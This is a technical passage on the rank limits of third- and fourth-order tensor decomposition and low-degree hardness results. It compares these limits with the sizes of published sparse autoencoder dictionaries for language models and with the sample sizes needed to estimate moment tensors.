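The terms with i = j are the signal and have norm of about 1. The remaining terms have norm of about m/d^{3/2}, as before. An earlier spectral method by Hopkins, Schramm, Shi and Steurer built a similar matrix whose unwanted part had norm of about m^{3/2}/d², so it worked only up to m = d^{4/3}, or 65,536 directions at d = 4,096. Ding and colleagues could not extract the directions directly from their matrix, because the usual way of separating them would leave a matrix of rank d. Instead, they combined four copies of the tensor into a sixth-order tensor and extracted the directions from that. The recovered directions are off by about √m/d, which at m = d^{3/2} is d^{−1/4}, or 0.125 for d = 4,096.

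*The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, November 20, 2026) still gives nearly d^{3/2} as the highest rank at which polynomial-time algorithms can decompose random third-order tensors. Sivan's result from the same autumn concerns Kruskal's condition, which applies only up to a rank proportional to d.

### Wein's theorem

The best evidence that d^{3/2} is a real barrier is a theorem that Wein proved about a slightly altered problem. The altered tensor is

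T = (1 + δ) w_1^{⊗q} + w_2^{⊗q} + … + w_m^{⊗q}

where q is an odd number of at least 3, δ is a positive constant, and each direction is uniform over all vectors with entries of ±1. The task is to recover w_1, the one direction that is slightly stronger than the rest. Without this asymmetry there would be no particular direction for an algorithm to aim at.

Wein considered estimators of the first coordinate of w_1 that are polynomials in the entries of T. Always guessing zero has a mean squared error of 1, since the coordinate is ±1. For m growing like d^α, he proved that as d goes to infinity:

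- if α < q/2, the best polynomial of degree C log d, for some constant C, has an error tending to 0;
- if α > q/2, every polynomial of degree up to d^c, for some constant c > 0, has an error tending to 1.

At order three, polynomials of modest degree go from almost perfect to almost useless as m passes d^{3/2}. Polynomials are worth studying because they can approximate many standard methods, including spectral ones. Evaluating a polynomial of degree log d takes about d^{log d} steps, which is slightly more than polynomial time. The theorem's hardness result extends to degrees at which evaluation would normally take exponential time.

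The theorem is relevant to tensors whose weights can lie anywhere between 1 and 1 + δ, because an algorithm that decomposed all such tensors could solve the altered problem by decomposing T and picking the term with the largest weight. It doesn't settle the original problem, in which all the weights are equal. This limitation matters little for activations, since features have unequal weights anyway, though the weights probably differ by much more than a small δ.

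The theorem is also evidence only about noisy tensors. Without noise, a trick recovers the strongest direction, w_1, however many directions there are. If δ = 0.1, that direction contributes 1.1 or −1.1 to each entry and all the others together contribute a whole number. The digits after the decimal point give the sign of every entry of w_1^{⊗q}, and w_1 follows. No low-degree polynomial can do this. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a few units makes the trick fail, even though the entries have a typical size of √m. Any tensor estimated from activations contains sampling noise, so the trick has no practical use, but it shows that other algorithms can succeed where low-degree polynomials fail.

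### The 2026 counterexamples

Researchers had hoped that the two would be equivalent for symmetric, noisy problems. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins made this hope precise for detection problems, where the task is to decide whether data contain a hidden structure or are pure noise. He conjectured that if polynomials of degree slightly above log n cannot detect the structure in data with size parameter n, then no polynomial-time algorithm can detect it once a little extra noise is added. The survey Wein (2025), *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, discusses the conjecture and the counterexamples then known to some of its variants.

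Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the standard version of the conjecture. He constructed random graphs on n vertices in which any small set of edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips. These sets can be as large as any chosen power of log n, up to a constant factor, so polynomials of that degree do no better than guessing. But a test that computes the rank of a certain matrix of edge products recognises these graphs in about n² steps, even after a small constant fraction of the edges has been randomised. The hidden structure comes from an error-correcting code. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) also uses a code. It describes a family of noisy equations that appears exponentially hard when judged by low-degree polynomials but can be solved in polynomial time. That family lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required.

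*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a more natural example than codes, which could be dismissed as artificial. The task is to detect whether a small share of the data points lie on a low-dimensional subspace. Checking whether a handful of points are nearly linearly dependent is enough, and this check is fast and tolerates noise, but low-degree polynomials fail at the task. The paper's pure-noise distribution falls outside the exact terms of Hopkins's conjecture, but researchers had been applying the low-degree method to problems of this kind.

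Wein's theorem still holds, because it is only about polynomials. Hopkins's conjecture never covered tensor decomposition, because detecting the hidden directions is easy there and only recovering them seems hard. But these results weaken the inference from "low-degree polynomials fail" to "every efficient algorithm fails". Carpentier and Verzelen, who cite Mao's result, still call such failures "one of the most convincing indications of a computational barrier". That seems fair for random directions, which contain no hidden code. In more than a decade since Ge and Ma, researchers have found faster algorithms but none that gets past d^{3/2}. There is good evidence that this limit applies to all efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

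### Three different quantities near d²

The figure d² turns up in three places in discussions of this comparison, and only two of them concern tensors.

At order three, d² is the scale at which the decomposition stops being unique, and here counting gives the constant as well. A symmetric third-order tensor has d(d+1)(d+2)/6 distinct entries. Each direction has d unknowns, if its weight is absorbed into its length. There are at least as many entries as unknowns as long as

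m ≤ (d+1)(d+2)/6

In the plane this gives 2, which is why the earlier example could recover two directions but not three. Above the count, there are infinitely many decompositions with the same number of terms. Below it, generic directions are unique apart from a few exceptions in low dimensions, as Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven proved in 2017. The constant in front of d² is therefore about one sixth:

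| Width d | d^{3/2} | Exact count, (d+1)(d+2)/6 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 262,144 | 2.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 8,192 | 741,455 | 11.2 million | 67.1 million |
| 12,288 | 1.36 million | 25.2 million | 151 million |

At order four, d² is the limit for efficient algorithms, and uniqueness lasts much longer. The same kind of count gives 2.9 billion directions at d = 4,096. The algorithms start from the d² × d² matrix

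c_1 (w_1⊗w_1)(w_1⊗w_1)ᵀ + … + c_m (w_m⊗w_m)(w_m⊗w_m)ᵀ

and search the space its columns span for vectors of the form v⊗v. If m is not too large, the only ones there are the w_i⊗w_i. Because of symmetry the matrix has rank at most d(d+1)/2, which is 8.4 million at d = 4,096, so this approach breaks down at half of d² at the latest. Ma and colleagues proved their fourth-order guarantee for up to d²/10 directions, or 1.7 million. It covers arbitrary directions with small random perturbations, whereas the d^{3/2} algorithms at order three need fully random ones.

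The third d² is a rough estimate of how many features a model of width d could store, and it does not depend on moment tensors.

Anyone quoting a threshold therefore has to give the order of the tensor with it. Carpentier and Verzelen ask which order a given number of directions requires. They study data in which each observation is one of K random centres plus Gaussian noise, which resembles the artificial case of one active feature per token. They find that, for low-degree polynomials, the order-q moments carry useful information only if d^{q/2} is at least K. Below that order, random fluctuations from the centres exceed the signal however many observations there are. With 33,554,432 centres, the lowest useful order is five at a width of 4,096 and four at a width of 8,192.

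The number of distinct entries in a tensor grows quickly with its order. At d = 4,096, it is 11.5 billion at order three, 11.7 trillion at order four and 9.6 quadrillion at order five. Known algorithms also fall short of the expected limit at some orders. In 2022, Wein knew of no polynomial-time algorithm at order five that could handle more than about d² directions, although the expected limit is d^{5/2}.

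### How little the exponents fix at d = 4,096

Except for the exact count, these thresholds are only growth rates. Wein warns in his survey that the sign ≪ in a statement like m ≪ d^{3/2} may hide powers of log d, or even a factor that grows more slowly than every power of d. Such factors matter at the widths of language models. At d = 4,096, d^{3/2} is only 64 times d, while (ln d)² is 69. A guarantee that fell short of d^{3/2} by two factors of ln d would therefore cover about 3,800 directions, fewer than simultaneous diagonalization handles. Ding and colleagues state their limit as d^{3/2} divided by a power of log d, so taken literally at this width, it might not exceed d.

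Wein's theorem has a version with explicit constants, which makes it possible to check. For nearly equal weights at order three, he proved that polynomials of degree D fail once

m ≥ 513 · D⁷ · d^{3/2}

At d = 4,096 and D = 2, the bound is 17 billion directions. Decompositions stop being unique at 2.8 million, so at this width the theorem doesn't rule out even degree-two polynomials in the range where a decomposition is worth looking for. The bound at D = 2 falls below the uniqueness threshold only when the width exceeds 150 billion.

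The explicit version of the positive half is looser still. It allows at most

m ≤ 0.096 · d^{3/2} / D^{81}

with D at least 3 ln d, which is about 25 here. The right side doesn't reach a single direction until d is around 10^166. These constants come from the technique of the proof, and there is no reason to think that real algorithms behave so badly. They do mean that the theorem establishes an exponent and leaves open where the transition falls for any model that exists.

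The hard region, where the directions are unique but no efficient method is known, is also narrower than a comparison of exponents implies. At d = 4,096, d² is 64 times d^{3/2}, but by the exact count uniqueness ends at about 11 times d^{3/2}. The constant factor in the d^{3/2} threshold is unknown, and changing it by a factor of ten would either close most of this gap or lower the efficient limit to a few times d.

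Of the order-three thresholds above d, only the exact count can be applied literally at such widths.

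## Counting the features and placing published dictionaries

Three counts of directions could be compared with the thresholds. Dictionary size is the easiest to look up. The number of live latents is smaller, sometimes by a factor of three. The number of features in the model itself is unknown.

The right count to compare with the rank limits depends on the question. A moment tensor depends only on the activations, so training a wider sparse autoencoder on them doesn't change the tensor's rank. Whether tensor decomposition could work on a layer therefore depends on how many features the layer has. The number of live latents shows whether an autoencoder has produced more candidate directions than tensor decomposition could return. Dictionary size is only an upper limit on the number of live latents.

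A dictionary can be small enough to fall within the limits of tensor decomposition even when the number of features in the layer exceeds them. Suppose a layer of width d = 4,096 has ten million features, and someone trains a dictionary of 65,536 latents on it. The dictionary size is a quarter of d^{3/2}, well inside the range where tensor methods work on random directions. But a tensor built from the same activations contains terms for all ten million features, more than three times the limit for a unique decomposition.

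### Dead latents, split latents and totals

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The third dictionary is eight times the size of the second but has only 4.3 times as many live latents. The decoder still stores a direction for each dead latent, but that direction plays almost no part in rebuilding activations, so it should not count.

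The share of dead latents depends heavily on the training recipe, so the 65% in the Sonnet dictionary is unlikely to mean that the autoencoder was running out of features to find. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, of which only 7% were dead. That leaves about 15.6 million live latents, more than in the Sonnet dictionary of twice the size. Gao and colleagues credit this to starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a suite of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses the same kind of extra loss term and reports negligible numbers of dead latents in almost every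 dictionary.

The count of live latents is also approximate. Templeton's and Gao's teams both call a latent dead if it does not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, but a latent that fires on average once every ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in that sample. Some of the 21.8 million dead latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary may therefore fire, but very rarely.

Several live latents can also divide up a single concept, which is called feature splitting. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest dictionary. In *Gemma Scope*, a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) think it plausible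 that the sparsity penalty encourages wide dictionaries to learn frequent combinations of features they already have. One latent for a common pair incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Live latents could therefore outnumber the underlying features.

The rank limits apply to one activation space at a time, so they should be compared with the size of a single dictionary. Totals across many dictionaries can mislead. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, nearly as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary, but they belong to more than 400 dictionaries trained at different places in the models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) advertise "millions of features" from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which come from 256 dictionaries with at most 131,072 latents each.

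### Why dictionaries have the sizes they do

The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both and found that the loss falls roughly as a power of the compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of steps. With ten times the compute, the best number of latents is therefore a little more than √10, or 3.2, times as large. They used this analysis to set the length of the largest run. The procedure did not use an estimate of how many features the model has.

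We cannot read the number of features from the error curves either. Gao and colleagues fitted a smooth formula to the reconstruction error in their GPT-4 results, a constant floor plus a power of the number of latents, m. With 32 latents active per token, the part above the floor shrinks as m^{−0.16}, so doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of it. The formula contains no size at which the improvement stops. If a layer had a definite number of equally common features, we would expect the error to fall until the dictionary reached that size and then level off sharply. The floor may come from unstructured noise in the activations, or from structure that sparse directions cannot describe.

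Lower reconstruction error would not prove that a larger dictionary is finding more features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space. We would learn nothing about the model from those directions.

Still, the largest dictionaries miss a lot. When Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The Sonnet dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton's team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

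Whether a concept gets a latent depends mostly on how common it is. Templeton's team tested this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. They checked whether each dictionary had a latent for each name and how often the name appeared in text similar to the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is roughly one token in twelve million for the largest dictionary. The frequencies are approximate because, for example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

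By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even if no latents died, this dictionary would be about 30 times the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary. If the growth rule above continued to hold, training it would take somewhat less than 900 times the compute used for that Sonnet dictionary.

Open suites allocate compute differently. Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3, mostly to cover every layer. It has dictionaries of about a million latents for only three layers of each of two models. Qwen-Scope uses a fixed 16 latents per residual stream dimension for ordinary models.

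A rule like this has a simple consequence for the comparison. If the expansion factor e is the number of latents per dimension, then m = ed and

m / d^{3/2} = e / √d

A dictionary has more than d^{3/2} features when its expansion factor exceeds √d, which is about 45 at a width of 2,048 and 64 at 4,096. With a fixed expansion factor, dictionary size falls relative to this threshold as models get wider. An expansion factor of 16 gives a dictionary below the threshold for any model wider than 256.

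### How many features a model has

Nobody has measured how many features a real network has to represent. Shi and colleagues list this among the field's main questions and describe one use for the answer. In a synthetic test, a network with exactly as many dimensions as features resisted all 1,000 attempted attacks, but designing a real network that way would require knowing its number of features. Templeton's team wrote that they had no estimate for Sonnet and no way of knowing when they had found every feature. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short", and doubted whether counting features was the right way to frame the problem.

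#### What fits in the space

The dimension of the space sets almost no limit on the number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of features a linear readout can recover from a d-dimensional activation is exponential in d when few features are active at a time.

This kind of limit is loose. Among m random unit vectors in d dimensions, the chance that a given pair has a cosine above ε in absolute value is at most 2e^{−dε²/2}. There are about m²/2 pairs, so a set with no such pair exists whenever m is below e^{dε²/4}. At d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions if the largest allowed cosine is 0.1, and 6 × 10^17 if it is 0.2. No one knows how much overlap a language model tolerates, so the guaranteed capacity could be below d^{3/2} or far above d².

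The number of features a model can store also differs from the number it uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* treats a feature as a property of the text, whether or not any model represents it. A text can have an unlimited number of properties, but the number relevant to a tensor is how many of them affect a particular layer's activations.

#### What a model can know

An informal estimate starts from the model's weights instead. A transformer of width d has weight matrices with on the order of d² entries each. If each item of knowledge takes a fixed number of entries, the number of items the model can store is proportional to d². Theoretical constructions and experiments on memorisation give some support to this quadratic growth. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, d² is about 67 million.

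Other estimates for the same model start from equally plausible assumptions:

- A dictionary of m directions contains md numbers. If the model's parameters determine all of them independently, m can be at most the number of parameters divided by d, which is 8.5 million.
- If the model has memorised six billion bits of information and each feature accounts for 12 bits, it has 500 million features.

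These answers differ by a factor of almost 60. At a width of 8,192, the order-three uniqueness count is 11.2 million, so the first of these answers is below it and the other two estimates are above it. The result of the comparison therefore depends on which assumptions are used.

The d² estimate also omits a constant that matters a great deal, since a model of this size has about a thousand times d² parameters. It covers the whole model, while a tensor describes one layer. Most importantly, a model can store a fact without having a direction for it. Templeton's team give the example of a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, which together pick out New York City. If models combine features in this way, they can store far more facts than they have features. They could also have more features than facts, because some features, such as position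 in a list, may not correspond to any fact.

Since the d² estimate has nothing to do with moment tensors, its agreement with the order-three uniqueness threshold is a coincidence of exponents.

#### Atomic features

The estimates above assume that there is a definite number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which this is true. The conditions are that the sparse linear model holds exactly, with M directions, at most K of them active at once and no negative coefficients, and that the directions overlap little enough for the coefficients to be recoverable. The inputs are also assumed to be rich, meaning that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths.

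Under these assumptions, no smaller dictionary can describe all the activations exactly unless it sometimes uses at least 2K directions at once. No dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K at a time. So only the original list is efficient in both its size and the number of directions it uses at once, and M is a property of the model. Peng's team call the listed features atomic.

The theory also predicts what happens when a dictionary is too small. Write p_i for how often atom i is active, and T(m) for the sum of these frequencies over all atoms beyond the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size m then recovers every atom for which

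p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. This fits the frequency pattern in the Sonnet dictionaries.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as i^{−α} with α above 1, it covers a number of atoms proportional to m^{1−1/α}. For α = 2 and m = 131,072, that is 362 atoms, up to a constant factor. Templeton's team speculate that concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i (α = 1). The guarantee would then cover almost no atoms. With ten times as many atoms as latents and C = 1, even the most common atom fails the condition. Peng's team report that simulated dictionaries recover far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

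They also tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Some splitting also reversed as dictionaries grew. One latent in the smallest dictionary responded to nearly all inputs with the prefix "a". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent missed most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. A general latent for "a" returned in still larger dictionaries. This loss of coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Part of the splitting therefore seems to come from allowing too few active latents, rather than from the number of features in the model.

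This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on something, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The test counts two directions as matching if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. In the earlier example of a parent feature and its child, the merged direction u + v was 45 degrees from the child's direction, so it would pass as a match for either.
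- The richness assumption fails when one feature implies another. Peng's team prove a separate result for that case, but it guarantees only that some latent fires on the right inputs. The directions stay partly undetermined, and directions are what a tensor decomposition is meant to return.
- Such dependence is common. In their largest dictionary for one of the models, they found 114,762 parent–child pairs among the latents.
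- Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values often learn different latents, which Peng's team themselves list as a reason for doubt.

The dictionaries in the experiments are also small enough that the rank comparison causes no difficulty. The two models have widths d of 3,072 and 4,096, so the largest dictionaries reach 0.77 and 0.5 times d^{3/2}. The experiments do not yield an estimate of M, which Peng and colleagues describe as unknown and probably very large.

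### Counting by frequency

For the efficient threshold, the total number of features may matter less than it seems. Very rare features have tiny weights in the third-order tensor, so they add little noise. By the earlier rough calculation, direction i can be found efficiently if

(c_1² + … + c_m²) / c_i² < d^{3/2}

Suppose all features are equally strong and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that c_i is proportional to 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64, so the left side of the condition becomes 1.64i². At d = 4,096, the condition holds up to i = 399. Only about 400 features therefore stand out from the complete tensor, no matter how many rarer ones are added.

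The algorithm described earlier, which subtracts the strongest terms first, would do better if it made no errors. By the time it reached feature i, only the rarer features would remain as noise. The sum 1/i² + 1/(i+1)² + … is about 1/i, so the left side becomes i, and the limit is again d^{3/2}. By this threshold, the algorithm could recover the 262,144 most common features, however many there were in total. In practice, errors in the subtraction would build up long before it recovered that many.

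So for unequal features, it is better to ask how many fire more often than a given rate than how many there are. This is also easier to answer, because the frequency rule for the Sonnet dictionaries links a rate to a number of live latents. The uniqueness count can't be limited to frequent features, because every feature with a nonzero weight can add to the rank, however rarely it fires.

### Dictionaries for models of known width

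The next table compares the largest residual-stream dictionaries for models whose widths are public. Qwen-Scope lists its models' widths. Llama Scope describes its 32K dictionaries as eight times the width of the model, so the model's width is 4,096. It also lists Gemma Scope's expansion factors, which match widths of 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 for Gemma 2 9B. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of about a million latents on all five sizes of Gemma 3, whose public configuration files give the widths. The GPT-2 small dictionary comes from Gao and colleagues.

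The column log m / log d gives the exponent x for which m = d^x. The last column is m divided by the exact order-three uniqueness count, (d+1)(d+2)/6. The rows are sorted by m/d².

| Model | d | m | m/d^{3/2} | m/d² | log m / log d | m / uniqueness count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
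| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 1.42 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 1.55 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1,048,576 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 1,048,576 | 4.4 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 4.9 | 0.08 | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 1,048,576 | 8.1 | 0.16 | 1.77 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 9.5 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.2 |
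| GPT-2 small | 768 | 131,072 | 6.2 | 0.22 | 1.77 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 1,048,576 | 27 | 0.79 | 1.97 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 1,048,576 | 65 | 2.6 | 2.15 | 15 |

Most open dictionaries are smaller than the ones in this table and have fewer than d^{3/2} latents. These include all of Llama Scope, and all of Qwen-Scope except the 131,072-latent dictionaries for the two models of width 2,048. Those two are mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters for their width because each token uses only some of them. The main exception is Gemma Scope 2, whose standard set for every layer includes a dictionary of 262,144 latents, more than d^{3/2} for every Gemma 3 model except the largest.

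Five of the models in the table have dictionaries above the uniqueness count or within 5% of it, and all five are small. Dictionary size is the same across the Gemma 3 family while width varies from 640 to 5,376, so the smallest model has the largest ratio. This model, which has 270 million parameters, is the clearest case of an oversized dictionary, although public discussion has centred on frontier models. Its dictionary size exceeds d², and its width is not in doubt. More than 93% of its latents would have to be dead for the number of live ones to fall below the uniqueness count.

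The same dictionary also shows why a latent count is a poor estimate of a feature count. Its decoder alone contains 671 million numbers, about two and a half times as many as the whole model has parameters. If the model had a million features in that layer, its parameters could not determine their directions independently, so many features would have to be combinations or variations of others.

Small differences between the exponents in the sixth column reflect large differences in dictionary size. At d = 4,096, doubling the dictionary raises the exponent by only 0.08. The uniqueness count corresponds to an exponent of 1.78, rather than 2, at a width of 4,096 and 1.72 at a width of 640. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has an exponent of 1.79, which is past the point where order-three decompositions stop being unique.

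### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

The two largest published dictionaries are for models whose widths are secret. The dictionaries in the 2026 suites are much smaller. The largest in Qwen-Scope has 131,072 latents, and the largest Qwen3 dictionary from He, Wang and colleagues has 65,536. Their comparison of open suites lists nothing above 256K, although it leaves out the million-latent Gemma dictionaries. The Sonnet dictionary from May 2024 therefore still appears to be the largest.

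The next table covers three model widths. The first two are common among open models, and 12,288 is the width of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. The GPT-4 autoencoder, reported to have 16 million latents, is assumed to have 2^24, or 16,777,216.

| Dictionary | Assumed d | m/d^{3/2} | m/d² | log m / log d | m / uniqueness count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all latents | 4,096 | 64 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
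| | 8,192 | 23 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| | 12,288 | 12 | 0.11 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, all latents | 4,096 | 128 | 2.0 | 2.08 | 12 |
| | 8,192 | 45 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 3.0 |
| | 12,288 | 25 | 0.22 | 1.84 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, live latents | 4,096 | 45 | 0.70 | 1.96 | 4.2 |
| | 8,192 | 16 | 0.17 | 1.81 | 1.05 |
| | 12,288 | 8.6 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.47 |

Both dictionaries have far more than d^{3/2} latents at all three widths, even without the dead ones. Whether they exceed d² depends on the assumed width.

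The full Sonnet dictionary exceeds the uniqueness count at any width below about 14,200, which includes all three widths. Its live latents exceed the count only if the model is narrower than about 8,400. At 8,192 the two numbers are practically equal, given that the 65% dead share is rounded. GPT-4's live latents exceed the count at the two smaller widths and fall below it at 12,288.

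## Checking whether there are enough activations

The rank limits apply to the exact tensor, but researchers can only estimate it by averaging over a finite number of tokens. The estimate may be too large to store or too inaccurate to be useful. Even a small error may hide an individual feature, because each feature's weight in the tensor is only about s/m.

### Storing the tensor

A moment or cumulant tensor is symmetric, so a computer needs to keep only one copy of each distinct entry. At four bytes per entry, the sizes are:

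| Width d | Order 3: distinct entries | Order 3: size | Order 4: distinct entries | Order 4: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 11.5 billion | 46 GB | 11.7 trillion | 47 TB |
| 8,192 | 91.7 billion | 367 GB | 188 trillion | 751 TB |
| 12,288 | 309 billion | 1.2 TB | 950 trillion | 3.8 PB |

Ignoring the symmetry makes the files almost 6 times as large at order three and almost 24 times at order four.

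Third-order tensors take much less storage than the activations used to compute them. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB of disk to hold eight billion activations from one site in Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 PiB for the whole suite. They stored the activations because regenerating them for every training run would have cost more. A tensor is a running sum, so a researcher can discard each activation after adding its contribution.

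The arithmetic is more demanding than the storage. At d = 4,096, each token updates all 11.5 billion of the tensor's distinct entries, which takes about as many multiplications as running a sparse autoencoder with 1.4 million latents.

Many algorithms never look at individual entries. They only need products of the tensor with vectors, and these can come straight from the activations. In tensor power iteration, for example, one starts from a guess v, multiplies the tensor by v twice, rescales the result to unit length, and repeats. If the activations h_1, …, h_N have had their mean subtracted, the product at order three is

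T(v, v, ·) = (1/N) Σ_n (h_n·v)² h_n

This is an average of the activations, weighted by their squared projections onto v, so the next guess moves toward what the most strongly aligned tokens have in common. For the fourth-order cumulant, the weights are the cubed projections, and we subtract 3(vᵀΣv)Σv from the average, where Σ is the covariance matrix.

Anandkumar and colleagues describe this shortcut and used it in a simulation with d = 100, one active feature per sample and little noise. They drew 1,000 samples for 500 directions (half of d^{3/2}), or two samples per direction. The average squared error of the recovered unit vectors was 0.083. Random starting points worked much better than the theory predicts.

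The shortcut takes about 2Nd multiplications per product, while building the third-order tensor takes about Nd³/6. The shortcut therefore takes fewer multiplications for up to d²/12 products, or 1.4 million at d = 4,096. A search for a million directions with a few dozen updates each would exceed that limit, so it would be better to build the tensor once. At order four the limit is d³/48, or 1.4 billion products, so the shortcut would be better for the same search and would avoid building the 47 TB tensor.

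### Estimating the tensor

We can use the score from the rank calculation to measure how far an estimated tensor is from the true one. Each unit vector v has one score in the true tensor and another in the estimate, and the error is the largest difference between the two scores over all v. This is the spectral norm of the difference between the tensors.

Tang and colleagues worked out how this error depends on N. They assume that the activations are independent samples from a sub-Gaussian distribution, which means that large projections in any direction are about as rare as for a Gaussian, or rarer. In units where a typical projection has size 1, and ignoring constants that depend only on q:

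- no estimator can guarantee an error below √(d/N), and one estimator achieves this rate;
- the plain sample cumulant, which puts sample averages into the cumulant formula, has an error of about d^{q/2}/N or √(d/N), whichever is larger.

At order two, the second expression is larger once N exceeds d, and the plain estimate is then as good as any. At higher orders, the first expression is larger until N reaches d^{q−1}, so the plain estimate becomes useful when N passes d^{q/2} but reaches the best possible rate only at d^{q−1}. For d = 4,096, these two thresholds are 262,144 and 16.8 million tokens at order three, and 16.8 million and 68.7 billion tokens at order four.

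The extra error comes from individual tokens. In these units an activation has length about √d, so it adds (√d)^q/N to the score in its own direction. Until N reaches d^{q−1}, the highest false peaks in the estimated tensor lie along the activations of single tokens in the sample.

The exponents q/2 and q − 1 are the same as in the rank limits because a sample moment tensor is also a sum of single-direction terms, one for each token. Here the exponents apply to the number of tokens, so d^{3/2} tokens and d^{3/2} features are separate thresholds with the same value.

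The estimator with the best rate is unusable at these widths. It covers the sphere with a fine grid of directions and estimates the average q-th power of the projection onto each one, leaving out very large projections. It then searches for a tensor that agrees with all the estimates. At order three, the grid has up to 13^d directions, a number with more than 4,500 digits for d = 4,096.

No one knows whether an efficient estimator can beat the plain sample cumulant. Tang and colleagues conjecture that none can when N is between d^{q/2} and d^{q−1}, and that no efficient method gives a reliable estimate when N is well below d^{q/2}. They prove that low-degree polynomials fail at a different task, detecting whether the cumulant tensor is zero, when N is well below d^{q/2}. This does not show that estimation is hard too. If a low-degree conjecture for their model holds, efficient detection can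 be harder than efficient estimation, because turning an estimate into a test requires computing its largest score, which is also hard.

For the same reason, it is hard to verify that an estimated tensor is accurate. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) shows that, if a conjecture about low-degree polynomials holds, no efficient algorithm can approximate the largest score of every tensor to within a constant factor. The unavoidable factor grows as d^{(q−2)/4}, up to powers of log d. However, a researcher can easily check one candidate direction by projecting fresh tokens onto it and averaging the cubes, with an error of about 1/√N.

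### Finding one feature in the estimate

To find features, the error in an estimate has to be small compared with a single feature's weight, so an estimate with a small overall error can still be useless. The heuristic calculation behind the rank limits also gives the number of tokens needed, but it leaves out constants and logarithms.

Suppose m independent on/off features have random unit directions and strength 1, and each fires on a fraction s/m of tokens. After centring, the average squared length of an activation is about s, spread evenly over d dimensions, so each coordinate has a typical size of √(s/d). A product of three coordinates then has a typical size of (s/d)^{3/2}, and averaging over N tokens reduces its random error to

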